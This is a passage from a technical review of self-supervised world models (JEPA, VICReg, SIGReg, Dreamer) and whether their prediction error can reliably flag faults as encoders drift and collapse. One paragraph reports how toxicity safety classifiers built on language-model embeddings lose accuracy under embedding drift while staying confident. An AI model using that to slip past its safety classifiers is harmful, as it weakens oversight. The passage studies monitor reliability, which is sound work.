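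In 20 grid-world tasks, however, only averaged targets preserved the number of directions, while encoders trained with detached targets lost some during training. The linear theory doesn't explain this difference, because its theorem treats both kinds of target alike. The stop-gradient may not have caused the whole decline, since these agents also trained their encoders to predict rewards over time, and agents trained on that objective alone lost directions too. An averaged target looks like the safer choice in practice.

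Real training also takes finite steps. If an encoder moves by ηG in one step, where η is the learning rate and G is the direction from the proof, then

ΦᵀΦ becomes ΦᵀΦ + η² GᵀG

The added term is never negative, so the features don't shrink. But they can grow unevenly, and when one shared direction grows fastest, the angles between the features shrink. Tang and colleagues found that the features lined up more as the learning rate increased from 0.01 to 10. Noisier predictors had a similar effect. The theorem held almost exactly at the small learning rates used in the main test.

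### Whether training minimizes anything

Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL's updates don't descend any loss function, so a falling loss may not mean progress towards a minimum. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved the conjecture for almost all data, for both stop-gradients and target networks, in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*.

The simplest possible model shows the reason. Let the encoder multiply its input by a, let the predictor multiply the latent by b, and let the input and the next observation both be 1. The loss is ½(ab − a)², with the second a held constant by the stop-gradient. The updates for a and b are then proportional to

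- for a: b(ab − a) = ab(b − 1)
- for b: a(ab − a) = a²(b − 1)

If both were slopes of a single function, the first would change with b at the same rate as the second changes with a. Those rates are a(2b − 1) and 2a(b − 1), which differ by a, so no function has these slopes unless a is always zero.

Updates without an objective could in principle cycle forever, as Shen and colleagues point out, but they don't have to. *PEIRA* (Arbel, Terver and Ponce, 2026) analyses encoders of any form combined with the best linear predictor, with a penalty on the size of the latents and of the predictor. It identifies a quantity that never increases during training and proves that training settles down, even though it isn't gradient descent.

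It may settle at zero, however, because a totally collapsed encoder is a stable end point in their model, alongside the useful ones. A feature survives the penalty only if the correlation between its values in the two views is at least 2√λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This threshold is 0.2 when λ = 0.01. If the two views are successive observations, an event that is nearly random from one step to the next would fall below it. Tang and colleagues' theorem has no such threshold because their training has no penalty. Practical systems usually have a penalty in the form of weight decay, and BYOL diverged when Grill and colleagues removed it.

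Ponce and colleagues measured how often a small linear model with weight decay collapses when its predictor learns step by step instead of always being optimal. Without a stop-gradient or a target network, such a model always collapses. Over 10,000 random trials, 82.0% of the runs with a stop-gradient and 92.8% of those with a target network reached a useful solution, and the rest ended at zero. These rates depend on how the trials were drawn and shouldn't be read as rates for large networks, but they show that neither method always prevents collapse.

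They also trained a smaller version of V-JEPA, a JEPA for video, for 300,000 updates. The loss reached its lowest value early. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the features rose at first, then declined late in training with a stop-gradient and levelled off with a target network, so the encoder with the lowest loss wasn't the best one. The weights also kept changing, although a fixed learning rate probably contributed to that. This may be the more serious problem for a monitor, because a long training run doesn't guarantee that the encoder has stopped changing.

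### What a target network does to a monitor

A target network might seem to solve this problem, because it changes more slowly than the encoder and could serve as a stable reference. How stable it is depends on the averaging rate. After n updates, the weights from before a chosen moment make up a share τⁿ of the average, which falls to one half when

n = ln 2 / (−ln τ)

The target network also trails behind. Suppose the encoder's weights move steadily by v per update, and let g be the gap between the two networks. Each update widens the gap to g + v, and averaging then keeps a fraction τ of it. The gap is steady when g = τ(g + v), which gives

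g = v · τ / (1 − τ)

| Averaging rate | Updates until half the old weights are gone | Steady gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 99v |
| 0.996 | 173 | 249v |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999v |

A higher rate makes the reference last longer but increases its lag. For small movements, an observation's latent changes roughly in proportion to the change in the weights, so the same calculation applies to latents. If an observation's latent moves by 0.002 per update, the target's latent trails it by about 0.2 at a rate of 0.99 and about 2.0 at 0.999.

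How much of this lag shows up in the error depends on the predictor. It trains on the target network's latents, so it can learn to forecast the trailing values as long as the lag is steady. When the encoder speeds up or changes direction, the lag changes and the forecasts are off until the predictor adjusts. In the door example, the baseline error was 0.04. If the encoder went from rest to a speed of 0.002 per update, with the target network's rate at 0.999, and the predictor didn't adjust, the forecasts could end up 2.0 away from the targets. That is a squared error of 4.0, a hundred times the baseline, even though every door still works. The error alone isn't enough to determine how much of it comes from lag.

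The opposite mistake takes longer to appear. Suppose the agent makes one update per step, the averaging rate is 0.99, and the door breaks. After 69 steps, encoder weights from before the break make up half of the target network's running average. After 690 steps, they make up less than 0.1%. The target network now reflects whatever features the encoder has learned since the break, and the earlier baseline was measured with a different encoder. At a rate of 0.999, this takes about 6,900 steps.

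Some training schedules slow the target network further. Grill and colleagues raised its decay rate from 0.996 to 1 over the course of training, so it stopped moving only at the end. At the halfway point the rate was 0.998, at which the contribution of the old weights halves every 346 updates. With a rate of 0, as in the best version of SPR with image augmentation, the target network has no lag and keeps no trace of the earlier encoder.

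A target network changes slowly, so it is not a fixed reference. Grill and colleagues' result of 18.8% shows how much performance an encoder can lose when its training targets never change. A monitor avoids this trade-off because it can compare against a fixed copy of the encoder while training uses other targets.

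## Regularizers and outside targets that keep latents informative

Stop-gradients and target networks change how training updates the encoder, but they don't constrain the latents themselves. Other methods add such a constraint to the loss. Some constrain the distribution of the latents, for example by requiring a minimum variance or a Gaussian shape. These mainly support premise 2 of the argument from a low error, that the latents have kept their spread. Others require the latents to predict something the encoder can't alter, such as the agent's action, a reward or the camera's image. These mainly support premise 1, that the latent contains the feature that changed. None of these methods ensures premise 3, that the same encoder produced the baseline and the current error, or premise 4, that the predictor has not relearned.

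### VICReg: a minimum variance for every coordinate

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, trained image encoders to give two altered copies of a photograph similar latents, and added two penalties to prevent collapse. For a batch of latents with d coordinates each, the penalties are

variance penalty = (1/d) Σ_j max(0, 1 − √(Var(z_j) + 0.0001))

covariance penalty = (1/d) Σ_(i≠j) C_ij²

where z_j is the j-th coordinate and C is the batch's covariance matrix. The variance penalty is zero once every coordinate has a standard deviation of at least 1, and the covariance penalty is zero when no two coordinates are correlated. The variance penalty uses the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance itself fades as the latents approach their mean, which is when the penalty matters most.

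The toy encoders from the discussion of collapse, each with a latent of two numbers, show what the penalties detect:

| Latent | Kind of collapse | Variance penalty | Covariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (door, lamp) | none | 0 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | complete | 0.99 | 0 |
| (door, door) | dimensional | 0 | 1 |
| (lamp, picture) | selective | 0 | 0 |

VICReg therefore supports premise 2 but not premise 1.

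The same limit applies to video models. In *Video Representation Learning with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Drozdov, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2024) computed the variance at each time step across a batch of different videos, so an encoder could meet the variance requirement by encoding only wallpaper that differs between videos. PLDM, an earlier JEPA world model that Maes and colleagues used as a baseline, adds a variance penalty computed over time within each episode. An encoder that reads only the wallpaper would incur this penalty because its latent never changes during an episode, but one that reads only a clock on the wall could avoid it. The extra penalties also make PLDM harder to tune, since its loss has seven terms and six adjustable weights.

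### SIGReg: a Gaussian shape in every direction

Two coordinates can be uncorrelated and still largely redundant. For example, the first could be drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the second could be either the same number or its negative, with equal probability. A scatter plot of the two forms an X. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are zero, even though the second coordinate adds only whether the sign was flipped.

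Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, use an X-shaped distribution of this kind to motivate a stricter penalty, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization (SIGReg). It pushes the latents towards a standard Gaussian distribution in all their dimensions:

1. Draw a set of random directions, each a vector u of length 1.
2. Project every latent in the batch onto each direction, which gives one number per observation, h = u·z.
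3. For each direction, measure how far these numbers are from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian.
4. Average the results, and draw new directions for the next training step.

Step 3 uses the Epps–Pulley test, which compares characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random number h gives the average of e^(ith) for every t, and it determines the distribution completely. For a standard Gaussian it is e^(−t²/2). The score for a batch of N numbers is

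T = N ∫ |(1/N) Σ_n e^(ith_n) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where the weight w(t) is largest near t = 0. With 128 latents and the weight e^(−t²/2), a batch in which every latent is zero scores about 52, while a genuine Gaussian batch scores about 1.1 on average. For the X, the revealing direction is the diagonal. Half of the projections onto it are exactly zero, which would not happen with a Gaussian.

One-dimensional tests are enough because of the Cramér–Wold theorem, which has a short proof. The characteristic function of the latent z at a vector v is the average of e^(iv·z). Any v is a length t times a unit vector u, so this average equals the characteristic function of the projection of z onto u, evaluated at t. If every projection is standard Gaussian, the average is e^(−t²/2) for every v, and only the standard Gaussian in the full space has that characteristic function.

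The theorem requires every direction, but training can check only some of them at each step. Drawing new directions at each step makes up for much of this shortfall. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 new directions per step could work better than thousands of fixed ones.

They also prove that an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction, is the best distribution when the later task is unknown. The result seems relevant to a monitor, though the proof for linear readouts compares latents that hold the same features at different scales, so it addresses how to arrange features but doesn't establish which ones to include.

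### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel applies SIGReg to forecasting. Its encoder is a small vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, which cuts the image into 14-by-14-pixel patches and produces 192 numbers. The transformer's last layer normalizes each latent separately, which would interfere with SIGReg, so a further small layer maps the result into a new space. The predictor is a second transformer, with about 10 million parameters, that reads up to three past latents and the actions. The weights through which actions enter start at zero, so the predictor ignores actions at first and learns to use them gradually. The loss is

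‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_(t+1)‖² + 0.1 · SIGReg(Z)

where Z is the batch of latents and SIGReg uses 1,024 directions. Maes and colleagues use neither a stop-gradient nor a target network. The gradient flows through the targets, and SIGReg has to counteract the resulting pull towards collapse, which is why the model collapsed when Min and colleagues removed it.

SIGReg gives a monitor a nearly fixed scale for prediction error. When the latents match the target distribution, every direction has variance 1 and the total variance is 192, so rescaling the latents can't shrink the error. VICReg sets only a minimum variance, so it doesn't fix the scale.

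But fixing the overall spread of the latents does not determine D, the distance between the latents of an open and a shut door. Suppose one coordinate equals 0.995 times a standard Gaussian wallpaper feature plus 0.1 times the door's state, which is +1 or −1. The coordinate has variance 1 and is almost exactly Gaussian, but D is only 0.2, half the 0.4 needed in the earlier example.

The Gaussian target can also require more variation than the environment has. In TwoRoom, the agent's position is two numbers, and LeWorldModel planned worse there than PLDM. Maes and colleagues suggest that a simple environment makes a high-dimensional Gaussian hard to match. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) gives the same explanation and applies the Gaussian penalty in several low-dimensional projections instead. However, the agent's position was as easy to read from LeWorldModel's latents as from PLDM's, so the penalty had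 not removed that information.

An encoder can fill the spare dimensions with noise. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructs a case with 513 possible scenes and 512 random signs, which are redrawn for every view of a scene. An encoder that keeps only the scene has zero prediction loss but fits the Gaussian badly, for a total loss of 2.18. An encoder that keeps only the random signs has a prediction loss of 1.25 but fits the Gaussian well, for a lower total of 1.27. Xu chose a difficult case, in which two scenes make up half of the data. The result means that the best encoder keeps some noise, not that it drops the scene altogether. That noise raises a monitor's baseline error and makes small changes harder to notice.

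### Recovering the action

An encoder can satisfy a distribution penalty by encoding details such as wallpaper, but these don't help identify the agent's actions. An inverse-dynamics head is a small network that predicts the action taken between two successive latents. Its target is the recorded command, which the encoder can't change.

Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, tested an inverse dynamics head in a two-room world where the wall moves between episodes. With a full loss that combined prediction, VICReg's variance and covariance penalties, a smoothness term and inverse dynamics, planning succeeded in 97% of episodes. Removing the variance penalty cut success to 47%, and removing the covariance penalty cut it to 46%. Removing inverse dynamics cut it to 1%, with both VICReg penalties still in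 place. The smoothness term may have contributed to that collapse, because it penalizes any change between successive latents, and the encoder can minimize it by recording only the wall, which doesn't move within an episode.

The inverse-dynamics term matters less when the scene stays the same. When Maes and colleagues searched for the best PLDM loss weights on PushT, they found a weight of zero for that term.

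Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel and relied on the action alone to prevent collapse. Their head has to pick out the right action from all N actions in the batch. If the encoder is constant, the head receives the same input for every transition and must assign the actions the same probabilities p_1, …, p_N each time. Each action is the right answer once, so the average loss is

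−(1/N) Σ_i log p_i ≥ log N

with equality when every probability is 1/N. A batch of 128 clips of four frames has 384 transitions, which gives a minimum of 5.95. The encoder can get below this only by keeping information that distinguishes the actions.

Planning success, averaged over three training runs, was:

| Task | SIGReg | Identifying the action |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| Reacher | 68.8% | 68.3% |
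| PushT | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 78.8% |
| Scene (an arm with a drawer, window, buttons and cube) | 58.0% | 80.0% |

Random actions succeeded in 52% of Scene episodes in a single run of 50 episodes, so the SIGReg model was barely better than chance there. Estimating the action by ordinary regression also worked on Scene (75.3%), but two of the three runs on Reacher collapsed. Many commands move Reacher's arm to similar positions, so even with a good latent, regression may do little better than guessing the average action.

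The PushT result shows the drawback of this approach. A linear readout explained 79% of the variance in the block's angle with SIGReg, but only 51% with action identification. The agent moves the block only by touching it, so the angle usually reveals little about the action. Inverse dynamics thus supports premise 1 for things the agent controls directly, but much less for everything else. It supports the premise for a working door, because the door's opening reveals the command to open it, but may not for a window that someone else closes.

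Boylan and Hokamp also checked that the prediction error still responds to impossible events. When they replaced the true next latent with one from a different clip, the error rose in at least 99.95% of clips under either method. But a jump to another clip changes most of the scene, so this result is only weak evidence that the error responds to a change in a small feature such as the block's angle.

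### Rewards and other auxiliary heads

An auxiliary head predicts some other quantity from the latent, often the reward. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, prove which distinctions such a head protects. Let p(o) be the quantity it predicts. The theorem assumes that

1. each observation o and action a lead to exactly one next observation, f(o, a);
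2. the predictor is always exactly right, so pred(enc(o), a) = enc(f(o, a));
3. the head is always exactly right, so head(enc(o)) = p(o).

Under these assumptions, two observations must have different latents if p differs between them now or would differ after the same sequence of actions. Suppose that two observations share a latent. By the third assumption, they have the same p. By the second, taking the same action from both leads to observations that also share a latent, and so have the same p. The same argument applies to each further action, so p remains equal after any sequence of actions.

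Yu and colleagues used images of zero to eight objects, where each action adds or removes one object and the reward is 1 at only one count. Training on reward and latent prediction together produced nine clusters of latents, one per count, even though the reward takes only two values. Training on the reward alone separated the counts only coarsely, and training on latent prediction alone collapsed everything into one cluster. The clusters sometimes spread out during training, and the published plots show them at their most compact.

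For a monitor, this supports premise 1 for anything that affects p. If the agent earns a reward for walking through the doorway, an open door and a shut door must have different latents, because the same steps forward earn the reward only when the door is open. The encoder can still discard details that don't affect the reward, such as a picture on the wall.

The theorem guarantees only that D is above zero. If its assumptions held, r would be zero and that would be enough. But a real predictor makes errors, and the theorem doesn't establish that D exceeds 2r. A door that sticks at random also violates the first assumption.

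The head's target need not be useful in itself. Yu and colleagues also had the head predict a fixed random function of the image, with 256 outputs, and the latents kept the objects' positions and some information about their colours and shapes. A target like this may suit a monitor better than a reward would, because nobody has to decide beforehand which features matter.

### Reconstruction and the Dreamer models

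The image is the most complete outside target. The Dreamer models train a decoder to reconstruct each image from the model's state. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that all the information the decoder needs must therefore pass through that state. This supports premise 1, although the pressure to keep a feature depends partly on how many pixels it affects, so leaving out a small key adds little to the reconstruction error.

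Surprise in these models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prior p, the latent's distribution given the history alone, and the posterior q, which also uses the new image:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_z q(z) log(q(z)/p(z))

If the prior gives a 1% chance to a shut door and the image shows that the door is certainly shut, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

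This divergence can shrink because the prior has learned to predict the posterior, or because training has pulled the posterior towards the prior. Zollicoffer and colleagues expect an image to have less effect on the latent as the divergence falls. When the divergence is zero, the image has no effect on the latent. The pull on the posterior corresponds to the gradient through the targets in a JEPA.

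DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), weakens that pull by splitting the loss in two:

- dynamics loss, with weight 1: max(1, KL(sg(q)‖p))
- representation loss, with weight 0.1: max(1, KL(q‖sg(p)))

Here sg marks a stop-gradient. *HarmonyDream* (2023) points out that the two losses always have the same value, but the dynamics loss trains the prior and the representation loss trains the posterior. Weighting them differently is called KL balancing, which dates from DreamerV2. The minimum of 1 nat is the free-bits rule. Below it, neither loss has a gradient, so training stops making the latents more predictable. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes the same minimum, and *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies that it applies to the sum over all the latent variables.

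Free bits can protect information about a door that sticks half the time. If the prior gives each outcome a 50% chance, encoding the observed outcome adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. As long as the rest of the latent adds less than 0.31 nats, the total stays below the 1-nat threshold and the KL losses, unlike a JEPA's squared error, don't push that information out of the latent.

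KL balancing and free bits therefore help with premises 1 and 2 by letting the posterior keep depending on the image. However, a monitor should use the KL divergence before the free-bits minimum applies, because a fault that raised it from 0.05 to 0.9 nats would leave both training losses at exactly 1.

Some newer versions drop the decoder. *Dreamer-CDP* instead predicts a continuous representation of the next observation, and one variant in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* penalizes redundant features. Without the decoder, these models no longer have camera images as a target, which removes some of the support for premise 1.

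### Equal losses, different features

Even in a world that doesn't change, the loss may not determine what the encoder represents. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) describes a favourable case in which the world's underlying variables are Gaussian and suitably related over time. The best encoder then recovers those variables up to a rotation of the latent's coordinates. Rotating the whole model preserves every distance, so its prediction error stays the same. But a new latent could differ greatly from one stored before the rotation, even though the world hadn't changed.

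Xu proves that encoders with equal losses can differ by more than a rotation. In terms of the room, suppose that the door usually keeps its state from one view to the next, the lamp flickers at random, and the latent is a single number. Using values from Xu's construction, two possible encoders are:

| Observation | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| door open, lamp on | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| door open, lamp off | 1.3 | 0.1 |
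| door shut, lamp on | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| door shut, lamp off | −1.3 | −1.3 |

Both encoders produce the same four values equally often, so their Gaussian penalties are equal. Their prediction losses are also equal because the lamp's next state is random. But with the lamp on, open and shut doors are 0.2 apart under encoder A and 1.4 apart under encoder B. If the predictor's error is usually 0.2, a broken door could go unnoticed with A but not with B. Xu shows that for every optimal encoder in this setting, there is an equally good one with different distances between states, though that doesn't mean training will move from one to the other.

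When the environment changes, a regularizer meant to keep latents informative can cause the encoder to drop a variable. Take the healthy toy latent (door, lamp), for which both of VICReg's penalties are zero, and suppose the door breaks and stays shut. If the model then trains only on new data, the door's coordinate becomes constant and the variance penalty rises to 0.495. The encoder can bring the penalty back to zero by replacing the door with the picture, which still varies between rooms. The penalty is then the same as before the fault, but the latent no longer contains the door.

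Outside targets depend on current data in the same way. Once the command to open the door has no effect, the door's state no longer helps an inverse-dynamics head recover the action. If the key no longer affects any future reward, states with and without the key can share a latent under Yu and colleagues' theorem. If the door is always shut, a decoder can learn to draw it without any information from the latent.

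## How a training encoder absorbs a change

Prediction error jumps when the door breaks. The encoder can then lower both this error and its variance penalty by encoding a picture on the wall instead of the door. As it shifts to features that are still easy to predict, the error falls to a low level, although the agent has not learned how the broken door behaves.

### Encoder drift and what resembles it

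Encoder drift is a change over training in the latent that the encoder assigns to one and the same observation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning*, measured it as

D(o, t; Δt) = ‖enc_t(o) − enc_(t−Δt)(o)‖²

where enc_t is the encoder after t updates. They trained an image network from scratch on photographs of products for sale online, and compared the latents of the same photographs 10, 100 and 1,000 updates apart. Over the two longer intervals, the latents changed drastically early in training and became fairly stable after about 3,000 updates. The drift slowed further when the learning rate fell. The photographs never changed, so all of this drift came from training.

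A plot of the prediction error can't separate encoder drift from three other conditions. Stored observations and a stored copy of the predictor can help:

| Condition | Latent of a stored observation | Forecast from a given latent and action |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in the data | same as before | same as before |
| Relearning by the predictor | same as before | different |
| Encoder drift | different | same or different |
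| Collapse | too close to the latents of other observations | same or different |

Drift in the data means new kinds of observation arrive, for example because a door broke or the agent moved to another room. Collapse refers to what an encoder leaves out at a given moment, so it can exist without any drift. An encoder that never represented the door is selectively collapsed even if its weights are no longer changing.

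Neuroscientists use a similar term, representational drift, more narrowly. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a lasting change in how a brain or network represents a task while performance on the task stays the same. If performance changes too, the paper calls it learning or forgetting. Encoder drift covers both cases, and a monitor has to distinguish them. In animals, single neurons often change what they respond to over weeks, while the information in a large population of neurons stays comparatively stable. An encoder can drift in this harmless way, or it can drift and stop representing the door.

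Drift may also be greatest in the encoder's final output, which is normally used to compute latent prediction error. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image networks on one task after another and tracked their responses to a fixed set of probe images. The later processing stages drifted most, though the coarse grouping of images into classes persisted.

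### From the fault to a low error

An encoder absorbs a change in the environment when the resulting prediction error disappears because the encoder has shifted to other features, leaving the changed feature unlearned. The smallest example has two features and a latent that can represent only one of them.

Let feature A be the angle of a door that moves slowly in a draught, and let feature B be the level of daylight in the room. The two are independent, and each has variance 1. From one step to the next, A has a correlation of 0.95 with itself and B has a correlation of 0.90. If the latent has variance 1 and correlation r, and the predictor multiplies it by p, the average squared error is

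E[(p·z_t − z_(t+1))²] = 1 + p² − 2pr

The error is smallest when p = r, where it equals 1 − r². Encoding the door therefore gives a minimum error of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and encoding the daylight gives 1 − 0.90² = 0.19, so training favours encoding the door.

Then the latch breaks. The door still swings over the same range, but almost at random, and its correlation drops to 0.10. The rest happens in this order:

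1. The old predictor still multiplies by 0.95, so the error jumps to 1 + 0.9025 − 0.19 = 1.71, about 18 times the baseline.
2. The predictor refits and multiplies by 0.10. The error falls to 0.99, because hardly anything about the door's next angle is predictable.
3. The encoder shifts its weight from the door to the daylight, which is as predictable as it ever was.
4. The predictor refits again and multiplies by 0.90. The error settles at 0.19.

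In practice these stages overlap, since the predictor and the encoder train at the same time. The latent has variance 1 at every stage, so a variance check always passes. If both features are Gaussian, the latent's distribution also stays the same, and so does a penalty such as SIGReg. But by the end the latent no longer encodes the door, so the latch could be repaired or break again without affecting the error.

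The final error after this nearly total fault is 0.19, just under twice the old baseline, so an alarm set at twice the baseline would switch off again. It depends very little on how bad the fault is. If a mild fault had lowered the door's correlation only to 0.91, the encoder would have kept the door and the error would have settled at 0.172.

Ordinary relearning produces a similar error curve. Suppose the fault instead made the door swing to the opposite side at every step, with a correlation of −0.95. The old predictor's error would jump to 3.71. If the predictor changed its multiplier to −0.95 before the encoder had moved far, the error would return to exactly 0.0975. This low error would be genuine, because the latent would still contain the door and the model would have learned its new behaviour.

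Absorption also requires more features than the latent can hold. A latent with two numbers could hold both features, and the broken door would raise the total error from 0.29 to 1.18 and keep it there. But if the room had a third feature, such as the wallpaper, the encoder could replace the door with that. Camera images usually contain many predictable features, so even an encoder with a latent of 192 numbers may have others it could switch to.

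### The flow from one feature to the other

The example assumed that training moves the encoder from A to B. A short calculation shows when it does. Let the latent be a mixture of the two features,

z = A cos θ + B sin θ

so that θ = 0 is pure door and θ = 90° is pure daylight. The variance is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle. Write a and b for the current correlations of the two features. The correlation of the mixture is

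r(θ) = a cos²θ + b sin²θ

Now apply self-predictive training with a stop-gradient, using half the squared error as the loss:

1. A small turn of the encoder changes the context latent z_t at the rate w_t = −A_t sin θ + B_t cos θ.
2. The slope of the loss along this turn is p·E[(p·z_t − z_(t+1))·w_t].
3. E[z_t·w_t] is zero, because A and B are independent and have equal variance.
4. E[z_(t+1)·w_t] is (b − a) sin θ cos θ, because each feature correlates only with its own past.
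5. The slope is therefore −p(b − a) sin θ cos θ, and training moves θ in the opposite direction.

With the best predictor, p = r, and the flow is

dθ/dt = r(b − a) sin θ cos θ

One unit of time is 1/η updates, where η is the learning rate. This kind of training preserves the encoder's variance, by the theorem of Tang and colleagues, so the variance stays at 1 without a separate rule.

Before the fault, b − a is −0.05, so any small weight on the daylight shrinks. After the fault, b − a is 0.80, so the same weight grows. Encoding only the door is still a resting point, since sin θ is zero there, but it is now unstable. An encoder with exactly zero weight on the daylight would stay on the door, with an error of 0.99. Training rarely gives an exact zero, however. In any finite batch, the door and the daylight correlate slightly by chance, which pushes the encoder off the resting point.

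Starting with a weight of 0.1 on the daylight, which is 1% of the latent's variance, the equation gives the following course:

| Time | Variance from daylight | Correlation r | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.108 | 0.99 |
| 11.6 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 16.4 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 18.5 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 20.2 | 99% | 0.892 | 0.20 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the whole process takes about 20,000 updates. The error barely changes for more than half of that time, then falls quickly. Someone watching the plot might conclude that the model had finally learned to predict the door. A smaller starting weight lengthens the plateau, and each tenfold reduction adds about 29 units of time. The plateau is long because r multiplies the flow and is only about 0.1 while the latent mostly encodes the door.

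A slow predictor removes much of this delay. Until the predictor refits, its multiplier p is still 0.95 and replaces r in the flow. A small weight on the daylight then grows at a rate of 0.76 instead of 0.08, so the encoder can start shifting weight away from the door during the error spike. The theorem requires the best predictor, so in this case something else must hold the variance at 1.

The stop-gradient doesn't prevent any of this. If the gradient also flows through the target, and a constraint keeps the variance at 1, the encoder changes in the same direction, twice as fast. Old data can prevent the switch, but only if there is enough of it. If a share q of the training data comes from before the fault, the door's effective correlation is 0.95q + 0.10(1 − q), which stays above the daylight's 0.90 only if q is above 94%. A replay buffer that mixes old and new experience in equal parts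 would make the switch slightly faster. The door's effective correlation would be 0.525, and the daylight's share would go from 1% to 99% in about 18 units of time instead of 20.2, because the larger r speeds up the flow more than the smaller gap between b and a slows it.

These results assume two independent features, linear maps, and a one-dimensional latent. A deep encoder may have to learn to extract the daylight from pixels before using it, which could take much longer, and auxiliary losses can keep it encoding the door.

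### False alarms when latents rotate

Drift can also cause the opposite mistake, a high error in an unchanged world. Suppose that the latent is an agent's position on an open floor, (x, y), and that the command to step right adds (1, 0). The predictor has learned this and makes no errors. Training then rotates the encoder, so that every latent turns by an angle φ around the origin, while the predictor stays fixed. A step to the right now adds (cos φ, sin φ), the predictor still adds (1, 0), and the error is

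(1 − cos φ)² + sin²φ = 2 − 2 cos φ

A rotation of 10 degrees gives an error of 0.03, 30 degrees gives 0.27, and 90 degrees gives 2. The agent moves as before and the distances between latents are unchanged, so the encoder has lost no information. If the predictor had trained along with the encoder, it would have learned the rotated step and the error would have stayed near zero. This false alarm therefore affects systems that update the encoder but leave the predictor fixed or let it lag behind.

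The same applies to any fixed detector that takes latents as input. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied safety classifiers, which are small models that flag toxic text using a language model's embeddings (its internal features). Developers often train such a classifier once and keep using it as they update the language model. Sahoo and colleagues used two small Qwen models to compute embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a linear classifier on part of the data. They then altered the embeddings of the test comments without retraining the classifier.

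A drifting encoder can ruin a fixed classifier while the classifier's confidence gives little warning. The toxicity classifier's AUC fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, which is chance, although the comments had not changed. Its mean confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 0.8.

The researchers simulated drift by disturbing the embeddings instead of updating the language model. They tried random noise, a shift in one fixed direction, and a mixture of the original embedding with a rotated copy. The rotation lowered AUC by about 49% in relative terms, slightly more than the noise, which lowered it by about 43%. The rotation result matters most here because this kind of rotation keeps the information, so a retrained classifier could use it again.

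The reported thresholds are less reliable. Sahoo and colleagues equate a drift of 0.02 with a turn of about 1 degree, which is right for a shift of length 0.02 in one direction. But independent noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. So the classifier failed under a large disturbance, at least in the tests with noise. The study also reports that the AUC fell to about chance under a fixed shift. This raises another doubt, because adding one vector to every embedding moves every score of a linear classifier by the same amount, so the ranking of the comments and the AUC should hardly change.

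### Evidence from agents that keep learning

Absorption follows from the equations in the two-feature world. Whether it happens in full-sized agents is an empirical matter, and the evidence is thin.

The early work comes from research on curiosity, which uses prediction error as a reward for exploring. Burda and colleagues wanted features that don't change during training, so they compared inverse-dynamics features, which the encoder kept learning, with the output of a random network that they never trained. Agents with the learned features beat a randomly acting agent in 75% of Atari games, and agents with the frozen random features did so in 70%. Compared directly, the learned features won in only 55% of games. Burda and colleagues suggest that the frozen network did so well partly because its targets didn't change, which made them easier to predict. Researchers had therefore recognized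 the problem of changing features by 2018. However, the experiments provide little evidence about detecting changes, because they measured game scores and the two kinds of features also differ in what they contain.

A later curiosity method, from Ermolov and Sebe's *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020), closely resembles the two-feature example. They trained an encoder to give neighbouring video frames similar latents, while constraining all 32 latent coordinates to be uncorrelated and have variance 1. The encoder trained for the agent's whole life, and a separate predictor's error served as the reward. They considered a well-known problem for curious agents, in which a television shows random images and the prediction error stays high forever. They argued that with their method, the latents of the random images would converge to the mean and become easy to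 predict.

This is an advantage for an explorer, but a monitor would lose any feature that became random, including a door with a broken latch. Ermolov and Sebe's loss also contains no predictor, so the factor r drops out of the flow in the two-feature world, and at r = 0.10 the encoder would move away from the door feature ten times as fast. Ermolov and Sebe argued the television case but did not measure it.

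The closest result from a changed robot is in Domberg and Schildbach (2026), *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. They trained DreamerV3 to walk a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and then cut the speed of the three actuators in its right hind leg to a third. Their monitor, which compared predicted sensor readings and rewards with the real ones, detected the damage and started fine-tuning both the world model and the policy. After about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, the robot walked steadily again. The average dynamics loss over nine runs, which measures how well the model predicts its own latents, rose at first and then fell "even below its prior level".

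The leg was still damaged at that point, so the experiment is good evidence that a low latent error after fine-tuning doesn't mean the world is back to normal. It is much weaker evidence that the encoder absorbed the change, because at least two other explanations fit.

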